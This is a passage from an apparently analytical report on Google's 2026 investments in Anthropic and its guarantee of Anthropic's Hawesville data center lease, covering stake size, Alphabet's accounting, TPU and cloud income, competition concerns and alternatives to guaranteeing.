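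### How Google built its stake

The size of Google's stake became public in 2025 through court documents that The New York Times obtained. Google then owned 14% of Anthropic and had invested more than $3 billion, according to DatacenterDynamics. It was due to invest another $750 million that September through convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares.

Google's investments grew much larger in 2026. In April, it committed up to $40 billion. It paid $10 billion immediately, valuing Anthropic at $350 billion, and could make the other $30 billion conditional on targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these are revenue targets, but that Anthropic blacked out the figures when it published the contracts.

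A linked agreement from March gave Google the option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Google exercised the option. The purchase counted toward money Google had already promised, so its remaining commitment fell from $20 billion to $10 billion (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Anthropic got cash sooner, but the total Google had promised did not rise.

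| When | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2025 | More than $3 billion | Several investment rounds |
| September 2025 | $750 million | Convertible debt |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | Anthropic valued at $350 billion |
| Between April and the listing | About $10 billion (inferred from what was left) | Part of the $30 billion |
| November 2026 | About $10 billion | Shares at $83, also part of the $30 billion |
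| Still available | $10 billion | Subject to conditions |

These payments are consistent with Lichtenberg's figures of about $23 billion before the listing and $33 billion after it. Google's paper profit at the listing price is therefore about $114 billion. It paid an average of roughly $14 a share before November.

Google's percentage stake in Anthropic has barely changed since 2025, even though Google has invested about ten times as much. Anthropic was also selling large amounts of stock to other investors, so most of Google's money went toward keeping its stake steady.

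Some reports give 13.7%, which comes from an earlier filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) based that figure on a smaller offering and a price of $74. Even 13.4% is now slightly high, because the banks that ran the sale exercised their option on 147 million extra shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Google is now at about 13.25%.

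Google is not allowed to own more than 14.99% of Anthropic, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If the November purchase had crossed the contract's ownership threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note. At $83 a share, Google could still buy about $20 billion of newly issued stock, twice what remains of its commitment, before reaching 14.99%.

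The cap gives Google a reason to support Anthropic in ways that don't involve shares, such as a rent guarantee. But with that much room left, the cap was probably not a pressing concern in November.

### The gains in Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet, Google's parent company, counts changes in the value of its investments as part of its profit, even if it hasn't sold them. In the first quarter of 2026, it reported investment gains of $36.9 billion. Molla's article *Google's business did great* attributes these gains largely to stakes in private companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX.

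Alphabet recorded a gain of about $99 billion on equity securities in the second quarter, or $77.1 billion after tax. This was more than two-thirds of its profit for the period. It isn't clear how much came from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic and SpaceX as the main sources but could not split the total between them. A day later, a second article in Fortune (2026) attributed most of the gain to SpaceX, which had gone public in June.

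In the third quarter Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on equity securities, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026).

Anthropic probably had little to do with the loss. Ehsan (2026), in *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*, reports that Alphabet's finance chief named SpaceX as the cause. Alphabet has roughly 12.3 billion shares, so 55 cents per share is about $6.8 billion, nearly all of the loss.

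Amazon, Anthropic's other large investor, values its preferred shares at the price last paid for similar ones. Cape Fear Advisors put that price at $58.90, from Anthropic's funding round in May and June, and Amazon adjusted its valuation by only $39 million in the third quarter. If Alphabet uses the same method, the recorded value of its Anthropic shares would hardly have changed either. The listing would then have raised that value by about $40 billion at once, because Google already owned some 1.65 billion shares and the price rose from $58.90 to $83.

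Alphabet doesn't name Anthropic in its 2026 filings, so outsiders have to infer what it gains as a shareholder. Cape Fear Advisors found that the filings refer only to "a private company", to which Alphabet has committed $20.0 billion. That sum matches what remained of the April commitment before the listing.

### Does the guarantee make the shares worth more?

Google's stake in Anthropic justifies the guarantee only if three things are true. Anthropic must be able to grow faster with more computing capacity. Hawesville must provide that capacity sooner or at a lower price than Anthropic could otherwise get it. Google's share of the resulting increase in Anthropic's value must exceed the guarantee's likely cost.

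Anthropic's accounts support the idea that it is short of capacity. It spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A company usually pays for expensive capacity at short notice only when it would otherwise have to turn customers away or hold back its own research.

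Data center capacity was not the only limit on Anthropic's growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts revenue growth at about 45% in the third quarter, slow by Anthropic's standards, and partly blames the models, because users disliked several Claude releases and OpenAI's rival model was impressive.

Hawesville will also open between late 2027 and mid-2028, when the shortage may be quite different. Anthropic has agreed to take up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, using Google's TPU chips, according to a funding announcement published by the Singaporean investor GIC. Hawesville's 401 MW is about 4% of those two deals combined. Mowshowitz still expects Anthropic to need more than it has ordered, and Anthropic's record so far supports him. But if demand is lower than expected, the company will have more capacity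 than it needs and will still be committed to a 20-year lease.

The second step, that Anthropic would otherwise get the capacity later or at a higher cost, is harder to defend. The site is valuable because the old smelter's power lines let it open early. But Anthropic signed the lease four months before Google made its promise, so the guarantee's contribution was to make the site easier to finance.

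Suppose TeraWulf could have borrowed the money without Google's guarantee, but at a higher rate. The comparison with other bonds suggested that the guarantee saves TeraWulf roughly $39 million to $118 million a year. If the rent was already fixed in July, TeraWulf keeps that saving, minus its part of Google's fee. Anthropic would have had the same halls at the same time for the same rent without the guarantee, so the guarantee would not make Google's stake in Anthropic worth more.

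The guarantee benefits Anthropic's shareholders more if, without it, TeraWulf would have started late, built less or failed to raise the money. This is plausible, since TeraWulf seems to have counted on a guarantor from the start.

But Anthropic could also have reassured lenders by putting up its own cash. Mowshowitz estimated that it had $131 billion on hand in October, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale. A few billion dollars in a reserve account might have satisfied the bondholders.

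Google's guarantee lets Anthropic keep its cash for other commitments. Zinner puts those falling due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. This helps Anthropic, but much less than saving the project would.

More capacity raises Anthropic's value only if it earns more than it costs. Hawesville's rent averages $950 million a year. The $10 billion of computers would add $2 billion a year if they last five years, and power would add perhaps $233 million if Anthropic pays for it, bringing the total to about $3.2 billion a year. If customers paid 50% more than that for the site's output, Anthropic would make a profit of about $1.6 billion a year, and a one-year delay would cost it roughly that much. Google's 13.4% share of that loss would be a little over $200 million.

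The 50% margin is an assumption. Anthropic might earn several times as much from the site in a severe shortage, or lose money in a glut. The share price could also rise more than one year's profit suggests if investors took the new capacity as a sign of lasting growth.

Even so, the calculation gives a sense of scale. If Google's maximum liability is about $9 billion, the higher of the earlier guesses, a 2% chance of losing all of it would give the guarantee an expected cost of $180 million, which avoiding a one-year delay would just about justify. At a 10% chance, the expected cost would be $900 million, and Google would need a larger benefit to justify it.

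### Other owners take most of the gain

Google alone provides the guarantee, but other shareholders own more than 86% of Anthropic and would receive the same proportion of any increase in its value. Google still gains if its own share of the increase exceeds the guarantee's expected cost. With a 14% stake, Google would recover an expected cost of $1 billion if Anthropic's value rose by about $7.1 billion. That is 0.4% of Anthropic's market value of roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading.

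This percentage is a little too low, because the $1.75 trillion seems to include shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. At the listing price, Google's $147 billion was about 10% of the $1.5 trillion Lichtenberg gives for the whole company, not 13.4%. Employee stock awards and Amazon's unconverted notes probably explain the difference. Calculating Google's gain per share avoids this problem.

| Expected cost of the guarantee | Rise in Anthropic's value needed, at a 14% stake | Rise needed per share, on 1.77 billion shares | As a percentage of $83 |
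|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.7 billion | 6 cents | 0.07% |
| $1 billion | $7.1 billion | 56 cents | 0.7% |
| $5 billion | $36 billion | $2.82 | 3.4% |

These figures show how large a rise would be enough, but they don't show that the guarantee caused one. Nobody could find its effect in the share price, because the price can move so much in a day. On 20 November, according to Zinner, Anthropic's shares traded close to $83 and then closed at $88.91, a difference worth about $10 billion to Google.

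The small percentages can also mislead, because a rise of $7.1 billion is more than the roughly $6.25 billion TeraWulf is putting together for the whole campus. Anthropic would have to gain that much from one site after paying for the rent and the computers, counting only the gain that results from the guarantee.

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing, slightly more than Google, so it would gain more from the same rise in the share price without guaranteeing anything at Hawesville. If the value of their shares were the only consideration, each company would prefer the other to take the risk. Google's willingness to take it suggests that it also expects something Amazon doesn't get, such as the fee or sales of Google's chips and cloud services.

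Google's Gemini models also compete with Anthropic's Claude for many of the same business customers. Google gets about 13% of any value Anthropic gains, but Alphabet's shareholders bear the full loss when Gemini loses business. If every $100 of value Anthropic gained cost Google more than about $13 elsewhere, Google would be worse off for helping. The actual cost is hard to estimate. Some of Anthropic's new customers would come from OpenAI or be new to AI, and Google earns a fee when they buy Claude through its cloud.

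### Does Google gain influence over a competitor?

Google's shares give it almost no formal say. They are Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so Google can sell its stake at full value. The 2025 court documents also ruled out a board seat or a board observer.

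Google would not control Anthropic even if its shares carried votes. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and that vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, elects the other four.

Contracts matter more than shares. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights that their shares do not give them, including conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing, but adds that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights to apply pressure. Google's remaining $10 billion is subject to conditions of this kind. That sum matters less to Anthropic now that its listing and the private share sale have together raised more than ten times as much.

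As guarantor, Google would gain the most power after a default, because taking over the leases would give it control of 401 MW of a competitor's capacity. It has less power before a default. Guarantors often insist on approving changes to a lease and receiving regular financial information. Both rights would be useful to a competitor, but neither appears in the published summaries of the Hawesville agreements.

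Google could also affect what Anthropic builds next. Until Anthropic has a strong credit rating, developers may want a guarantor for each new site, and Google is free to refuse. Google has already signed the Hawesville guarantee, so it can't withhold that one. Anthropic can look for other guarantors or offer its own cash, and a strong rating would remove most of the need for a guarantor.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns of conflicts of interest that are hard to foresee or limit. It also warns that these companies may learn things about its operations that help their own AI businesses. Google might learn more if it studied Anthropic's finances closely as a guarantor.

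Competition authorities examined the relationship when it was much smaller. In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed its case after deciding that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Google had not gained material influence over the company.

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024, when Lina Khan was its chair. A year later, its staff warned in a report that such deals could make it harder for an AI developer to change cloud provider and could give the cloud company sensitive information. They did not conclude that Google had broken the law. In November 2026, Khan told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reports.

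The biggest threat to Google's stake came from the US government's case over its search monopoly. The Justice Department initially proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the proposal in March 2025. Judge Amit Mehta did not order a sale when he ruled on remedies that September. An appeal is unlikely to revive the proposal because the department withdrew it.

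All three decisions came before Google's $40 billion commitment and the guarantee. The UK authority's finding is now the most open to question because it concerned Google's influence over Anthropic. Google still has no vote, but since that finding it has invested about $30 billion more and agreed to guarantee Anthropic's rent at Hawesville.

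## What Google gains as a seller of cloud services and chips

Google may have a reason to back Hawesville that Amazon lacks, because the computers Anthropic installs there could contain Google's own chips.

Anthropic's spending reaches Google in three ways. Anthropic rents computing capacity in Google's data centers. It leases Google's AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), through the chip company Broadcom and puts them in buildings that other companies own. It also pays Google a fee when customers buy Claude through Google Cloud.

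| What Anthropic pays for | Who receives the payment | Published amount | What Google earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in Google's data centers | Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | The payment, minus the cost of chips, buildings and power |
| TPUs in other companies' buildings | Broadcom, or a company that buys the chips and leases them out | $161.2 billion of Broadcom equipment leases | An unknown share of the price |
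| Sales of Claude through Google Cloud | Google | None for Google alone | A fee on the sales |

Google doesn't run the Hawesville campus, so the opening won't directly increase what Anthropic pays for space in Google's own data centers. The campus could still bring Google more income from chips and a little more from fees.

### Computing in Google's own data centers

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use much more of Google's cloud. The agreement brings one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of capacity online in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, Anthropic described the deal as part of a strategy of using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and said Amazon remained its main training partner.

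Anthropic, Google and Broadcom agreed in April 2026 on another 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, due to come online from 2027. Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. Google Cloud (2026) said Anthropic would get the new capacity both through cloud services and as "Google-built TPUs supplied through Broadcom", but did not say how much would come through each.

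For the cloud part, Anthropic must pay a minimum even if it uses less. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic put the minimum at about $114.5 billion through July 2033, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). A week later the minimum was $121.3 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The increase probably reflects contract changes the two companies made during October.

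If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Sean calculates that the minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, about 17 times the average rent at Hawesville. The total minimum is only about 14% of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments that Rijo found in the November amendment.

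An earlier press report gave a figure for Google of $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has disclosed. Chen, in *The Google TPU Deal in Numbers*, traces the figure to the technology news site The Information and says it covers both cloud services and TPUs built by Broadcom. That could explain the gap, but Zinner cautions that the prospectus does not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

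Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, and Google is one of the suppliers. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on delivery, prices and deployment conditions.

Google has to deliver the computing before it can count the money as revenue, and it has to pay for the equipment and power. If Google kept 20% as profit, which is only an assumption, the minimum would earn it about $3.3 billion a year. Anthropic also might not have the money when a bill is due, despite the contract, so Google would have reason to care about Anthropic's finances even if it owned no Anthropic shares.

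### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases for buildings outside Google's cloud, but Broadcom supplies them, and Anthropic pays Broadcom. The October prospectus lists $161.2 billion of these equipment leases, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). Most of that is probably a single five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity, which Reuters described in an article on KSL, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

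Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic, about a third of the cost of that lease. Rijo found in the contracts published with the prospectus that each note replaces rent an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for chips, so Anthropic can't use the notes to borrow cash. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years if nobody converted or repaid it.

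Outside investors are paying for another batch of TPUs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only to buy TPU racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Apollo-managed funds, Blackstone and several banks committed to lend it $34.5 billion, enough for more than one gigawatt of equipment. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and the company repays the debt from Anthropic's lease payments.

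Broadcom supports $30 billion of this debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then covers what the supported investors are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such support and pays 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on the largest supported part. Epoch AI treats the gap of 2.75 percentage points as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unsupported investors are also repaid last. The limit is a little above the 2.25-point gap between TeraWulf's Google-backed bonds and Applied Digital's bonds in autumn 2025.

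A second vehicle of about $36 billion may follow, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast's total of $71 billion for Anthropic's chip-lease debt seems to include this second deal, even though the talks were still preliminary.

Google's income from these chips is unknown. Broadcom might pay it a design fee, a share of the price, or something else, but neither company has published the terms. Anthropic also blacked out the price of each pod of chips in the contracts it filed. Epoch AI judges that both Google and Broadcom benefit commercially as more TPUs go into use.

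Suppliers in other industries often increase sales by helping their customers borrow. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was putting "a massive amount of its balance sheet" into this kind of support and that Broadcom had to follow. Broadcom's support pays for chips, but the chips also need buildings with power, and Google has concentrated on the buildings.

Google was already supporting buildings for Anthropic before Hawesville. Epoch AI lists five data center projects that are to house Anthropic's TPUs, with 1,428 MW of critical IT load and about $15.2 billion of debt. They include TeraWulf's Lake Mariner and Abernathy. Fluidstack supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google backs Fluidstack's rent.

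### Fees on Claude

Anthropic signs its own contracts with customers who come through a cloud marketplace, and it pays the cloud company a fee. Sales through these marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. On revenue of $16.3 billion, that is about $7.8 billion through Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined.

Anthropic has not disclosed what share of these sales Google handled or what fee Google charged. If Google handled a third of them and charged 10%, it would have earned about $260 million in six months.

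The extra fees from Hawesville would be much smaller. The earlier estimate of Anthropic's profit there assumed that customers would pay about $4.8 billion a year for the site's output. If 48% of that came through cloud marketplaces, and Google again handled a third of those sales and charged 10%, Google would earn about $77 million a year. This income wouldn't depend much on the chips at Hawesville, because Anthropic manages its computing as one pool and can move work between sites.

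### Which chips will go to Hawesville?

Anthropic, TeraWulf and Google do not appear to have named the chips. In its August plan, TeraWulf refers to "compute infrastructure (e.g., server racks)" costing about $10 billion, which could include any kind of chip.

The cost is consistent with the use of TPUs. It is $25 million to $27 million per megawatt, depending on whether the site has 401 MW or the plan's lower figure of 370 MW. The vehicle that buys TPUs is spending $34.5 billion on more than one gigawatt, or at most $34.5 million per megawatt, and about $24 million if its racks fill all five of the earlier sites. But TeraWulf's figure is a round estimate of another company's spending, and Nvidia's systems might cost a similar amount.

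Anthropic's wider plans are better evidence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a program called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases computing equipment and partners provide and manage the buildings. Hawesville fits this description well. Forlini links the program to the $125.2 billion lease, and Reuters identifies the equipment in that lease as TPUs. So Google designed the chips in the largest known supply for such buildings.

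The dates also fit, since the new TPU capacity starts to arrive in 2027 and Hawesville's first halls should open late that year. Anthropic (2026) expects to place the vast majority of that capacity in the United States. Anthropic will also need more space. The first vehicle's racks will take more than one gigawatt of the roughly 1.4 gigawatts available at the five earlier sites. Even if Google put half of the additional 3.5 gigawatts in its own data centers, Anthropic would still need space for 1.75 gigawatts, over four times Hawesville's capacity.

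However, Anthropic could have leased Hawesville without having decided which AI chips to install there. Its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", according to its prospectus, as quoted in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Accelerators are AI chips, and Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. The site it rents in Norway, which Volta is developing, is to use Nvidia hardware, so Anthropic doesn't reserve its rented sites for TPUs.

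The first TPU vehicle doesn't seem to be supplying Hawesville. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the reported locations of the vehicle's chips as New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists the Kentucky lease separately from the vehicle. This is little evidence about which chips will go to Kentucky, though, because the vehicle should have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, before any hall at Hawesville is open. The campus would have to be filled from a later batch in any case.

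Anthropic secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. For halls that open at the end of 2027, it would have to choose chips between about June and December 2026. Google signed the guarantee in November, so Anthropic may have already chosen the first chips or may have been negotiating for them alongside the guarantee. It could wait until the first half of 2027 to choose chips for the last halls.

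The size and timing of Anthropic's TPU orders make TPUs the most likely choice for most of the campus, though Anthropic could mix them with other chips because it is renting three separate buildings. Google also backed the rent at five earlier sites meant for TPUs, which is a fair reason to expect them at a sixth. But it would be circular to infer the chips from Google's guarantee and then use the chips to explain why Google gave it.

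### If Anthropic installs TPUs

If Google earned 10% of the $10 billion that Anthropic spends on computers, it would make $1 billion, or $200 million a year if the chips last five years. The $1 billion is more than both earlier estimates of the guarantee's expected cost, $180 million and $900 million.

However, this credits the guarantee with every TPU at Hawesville. Anthropic had already agreed to lease large numbers of them and might have put the same chips somewhere else without Hawesville. If there was a one-in-five chance that, without Google, the project would have failed and Google would have lost the sale, the guarantee would be worth $200 million in chip income, only slightly more than the lower estimate of its cost.

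Anthropic can't use a rack until it has a powered hall to put it in, and its payments for TPUs from 2028 to 2031 depend partly on how and where it deploys them. If suitable sites are scarce, each new one may let Google sell chips it otherwise couldn't, or sell them sooner. Google gains much less if Anthropic has plenty of other sites to choose from.

Broadcom has accepted a risk of up to $29 billion on $34.5 billion of equipment debt, which is large compared with the sale. Google's maximum risk at Hawesville might be between $5.25 billion and $9 billion, on computers worth about $10 billion. By that comparison, the guarantee looks fairly ordinary for a chip supplier. But Google probably receives a smaller share of the price than Broadcom does, so chip income alone gives it a weaker reason to take such a risk.

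Google might also sell several generations of chips into the same buildings. Anthropic's Broadcom leases run for five years and its Hawesville lease runs for 20, so Anthropic may replace the computers three times. If Google earned 10% of $10 billion on each of the four sets, it would earn $4 billion in total, ignoring price changes.

Google can't count on those later sales. Anthropic has spent years on software that distributes its work among different kinds of chips, which makes it easier to change suppliers. Google's guarantee will probably end well before the chips are first replaced, around 2033, so Google couldn't use it to influence the choice of supplier.

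### If Anthropic installs other chips

If Hawesville uses Nvidia hardware, Nvidia will earn the chip income, and Google will have guaranteed the rent on a building that houses a competitor's chips. If it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google will be helping a rival in both chips and cloud services. A careful guarantor would try to prevent this by making TPUs a condition of its support. The published summaries of the agreements mention no such condition, but they are short and may omit one.

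Google would still gain from the site by collecting its fee for the guarantee and perhaps $77 million a year on sales of Claude. Anthropic would also have more income to pay its cloud bills. At the 50% margin assumed earlier, Hawesville would earn Anthropic $1.6 billion a year in profit, about a tenth of its minimum payments to Google.

These benefits seem too small or too indirect to explain the guarantee on their own. Anthropic has many sources of income, and it will owe Google the minimum whether or not Hawesville opens. If so, selling chips would give Google little reason to guarantee the rent, and its shares in Anthropic would have to justify most of the risk.

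### Could Hawesville take business from Google Cloud?

Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects the program to make up a growing share of its computing spending. By guaranteeing the rent at Hawesville, Google may be helping a large customer buy less from its cloud.

The cloud business Google loses could be worth more than its chip income. Running Hawesville will cost Anthropic about $3.2 billion a year, including rent, computers and power. If Google supplied the same computing for that price and kept 20%, it would earn $640 million a year, over three times the $200 million from selling TPUs. But it would also have to pay for the building and computers itself, so this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the cloud business. Still, Google would probably prefer Anthropic as a cloud customer if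 it had space to offer.

Indirect evidence suggests that Google doesn't have enough space. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", though this doesn't show that Google has already turned it away. Anthropic's deal with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is stronger evidence. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. It probably wouldn't pay a competitor so much if its usual suppliers could meet its needs in time, although it also likes to spread its business among several suppliers.

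Anthropic's minimum payments also limit Google's losses. If Anthropic moves work from Google Cloud to Hawesville, it still owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, so Google can lose only the spending above that minimum. That spending could be substantial, because Anthropic's needs may soon exceed what it has promised Google. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 77% from the quarter before.

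Google also could not have kept this business simply by refusing the guarantee, because Anthropic had already signed the Hawesville lease. By November, Google was mostly choosing whether to support a site that might use its chips. A refusal would have brought the work back to Google's cloud only if the project had failed and Google had room for it.

The protection from the minimum payments ends in July 2033, about five years after the last halls should open. Google and Anthropic will then have to agree on new terms or let the business shrink. Anthropic will be able to compare Google's prices with its own costs at Hawesville, where it will still have more than 14 years left on the lease.

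## Why Google guarantees a lease instead of building or renting the site itself

Google owns and rents many data centers, so it had several ways besides a guarantee to help Anthropic get another 400 MW. It could have built a campus, rented Hawesville itself and sublet it to Anthropic, lent TeraWulf the money, or bought more Anthropic shares. Building or lending would have taken billions of dollars upfront. Renting would have taken little cash at first, but Google would have owed rent until the late 2040s.

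### Alphabet's spending in 2026

Google has less spare cash than it used to. Its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centers, servers and chips for AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion of this in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion. That left free cash flow, the cash remaining after capital spending, at minus $9.1 billion. It had also been negative in the second quarter.

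Alphabet covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock. 张 reports in *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单* that Alphabet's debt had already grown from $23.6 billion to $98 billion in the year to June.

Google could still have paid for Hawesville. TeraWulf expected the campus to cost $4 billion to $4.5 billion, which Alphabet spends in about eight days at its third-quarter pace. Paying for every site Google supports would cost much more. By mid-2026 it had backed leases at about ten projects with roughly 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, 张 reports. At Hawesville's estimated cost per megawatt, those buildings would cost about $24 billion to $27 billion, more than Alphabet's free cash flow of $19.7 billion for the twelve months to September.

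### Five ways to secure the capacity

The table applies each method to a campus of Hawesville's size. The accounting column follows the usual American rules, except for the guarantee, which is shown the way Alphabet reports its existing guarantees.

| Method | Cash at the start | Time to power | Accounting | Control | Risk Google keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a data center | $4 billion to $4.5 billion, plus about $10 billion if Google supplies the computers | Possibly years longer, unless the site already has a grid connection | Property and equipment; the spending reduces free cash flow | Full | Overruns, delays, and empty halls if Anthropic leaves |
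| Rent Hawesville and sublet it | Little before the halls open | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | A lease liability of perhaps $11 billion to $12 billion, with a matching asset | Google decides who uses the halls, within the terms of the sublease | About $19 billion of rent, whether or not Anthropic pays |
| Lend to TeraWulf | About $5.25 billion | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | A loan, minus expected losses | A lender's rights, probably with a claim on the campus | Construction, refinancing, and Anthropic's ability to pay |
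| Invest more in Anthropic | The price of the shares | No direct effect | An investment; changes in its value affect profit | Almost none | A fall in the share price |
| Guarantee the rent | None | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | A credit derivative at its estimated value | Little before a default; a right to take over the lease afterward | Anthropic's default, from each building's completion until Anthropic has the rating |

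By November, Google could no longer choose freely among all five options. Anthropic had signed the lease in July, so Google could have rented Hawesville only if Anthropic had given up the lease. Google could realistically make a loan, buy more shares, give a guarantee or do nothing. Comparing the guarantee with building or renting is more useful for the months before July, and for explaining why Google has backed so many developers' sites.

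### Why a developer can be faster

A utility can't normally connect hundreds of megawatts on request. It has to study whether its network can carry the load, and it may then need to build lines and a substation. Large transformers can take a long time to arrive. A company that starts with an empty field has to wait for all of this, which can take longer than putting up the buildings.

TeraWulf should avoid most of this wait at Hawesville by using the old smelter's grid connection. It expects to hand over the first data halls less than two years after buying the site.

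TeraWulf also started work on the site before it had a tenant. Fluor began preliminary work in March, four months before Anthropic signed. If Google had started looking for a site in July, it would have been months behind even with an equally good one.

Google could also have bought an old smelter. TeraWulf paid $200 million in cash for this one, which is less than Alphabet's capital spending in half a day. Developers do the work of finding these sites and are willing to buy them before anyone has agreed to pay rent. TeraWulf has another large site in Kentucky, the planned one-gigawatt Muskie campus, according to ServerNews. By backing several developers, Google can support many sites at once without running each project.

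The time saved depends on what else Google had available, and it may have had a connected site of its own. But Google seems to face the same shortages as everyone else. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet has given $22.8 billion of separate guarantees, mainly so that its partners can order power equipment with long delivery times.

The need for speed explains why Google would use a developer's site but not why it would guarantee the lease, because TeraWulf would have finished the halls at the same time if Google had been its tenant or its lender.

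### Cash and accounting

Free cash flow doesn't fully show how much cash Google has left to spend, because it subtracts capital spending but not loans or purchases of shares. If Google had lent TeraWulf $5.25 billion, Google would have had that much less to spend, but its reported free cash flow would have stayed the same.

Renting the site would have required little cash before late 2027, but it would have added a large liability. If Google had discounted 20 years of Hawesville rent at 5% a year, the liability would have been about $11 billion to $12 billion. Subletting to Anthropic would not have removed it, because Google would still have owed TeraWulf the rent.

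Sean reports that Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started, mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure, with terms of up to 26 years. So it doesn't avoid leases in general, but it may prefer to keep long ones for computing that it will use itself or sell through its own cloud.

Alphabet records its lease guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. To value them, it estimates how likely a default is, when it might happen and how much it could recover. According to 张, Alphabet recorded all its guarantees at a total of $815 million in mid-2026, about 1.9% of the most it could have to pay. At the same ratio, it would record a Hawesville guarantee with a maximum of $5.25 billion to $9 billion at about $98 million to $167 million.

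That is tiny compared with a $12 billion lease liability. It is also close to $180 million, the lower earlier estimate of what the guarantee might cost Google, which assumed a 2% chance of losing $9 billion. But Alphabet's figure depends on its own assumptions, and if Anthropic's finances got worse, Alphabet would have to raise the figure and report a loss even before it paid anything under the guarantee.

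The guarantee looks better than a lease mainly because Google owes less under it. Google pays only after a default, and its guarantee will probably end long before the lease does. The accounting treatment is probably not the main appeal, since Alphabet also publishes the maximum it could owe under the guarantee, where investors and rating agencies can see it.

### Control, income and risk

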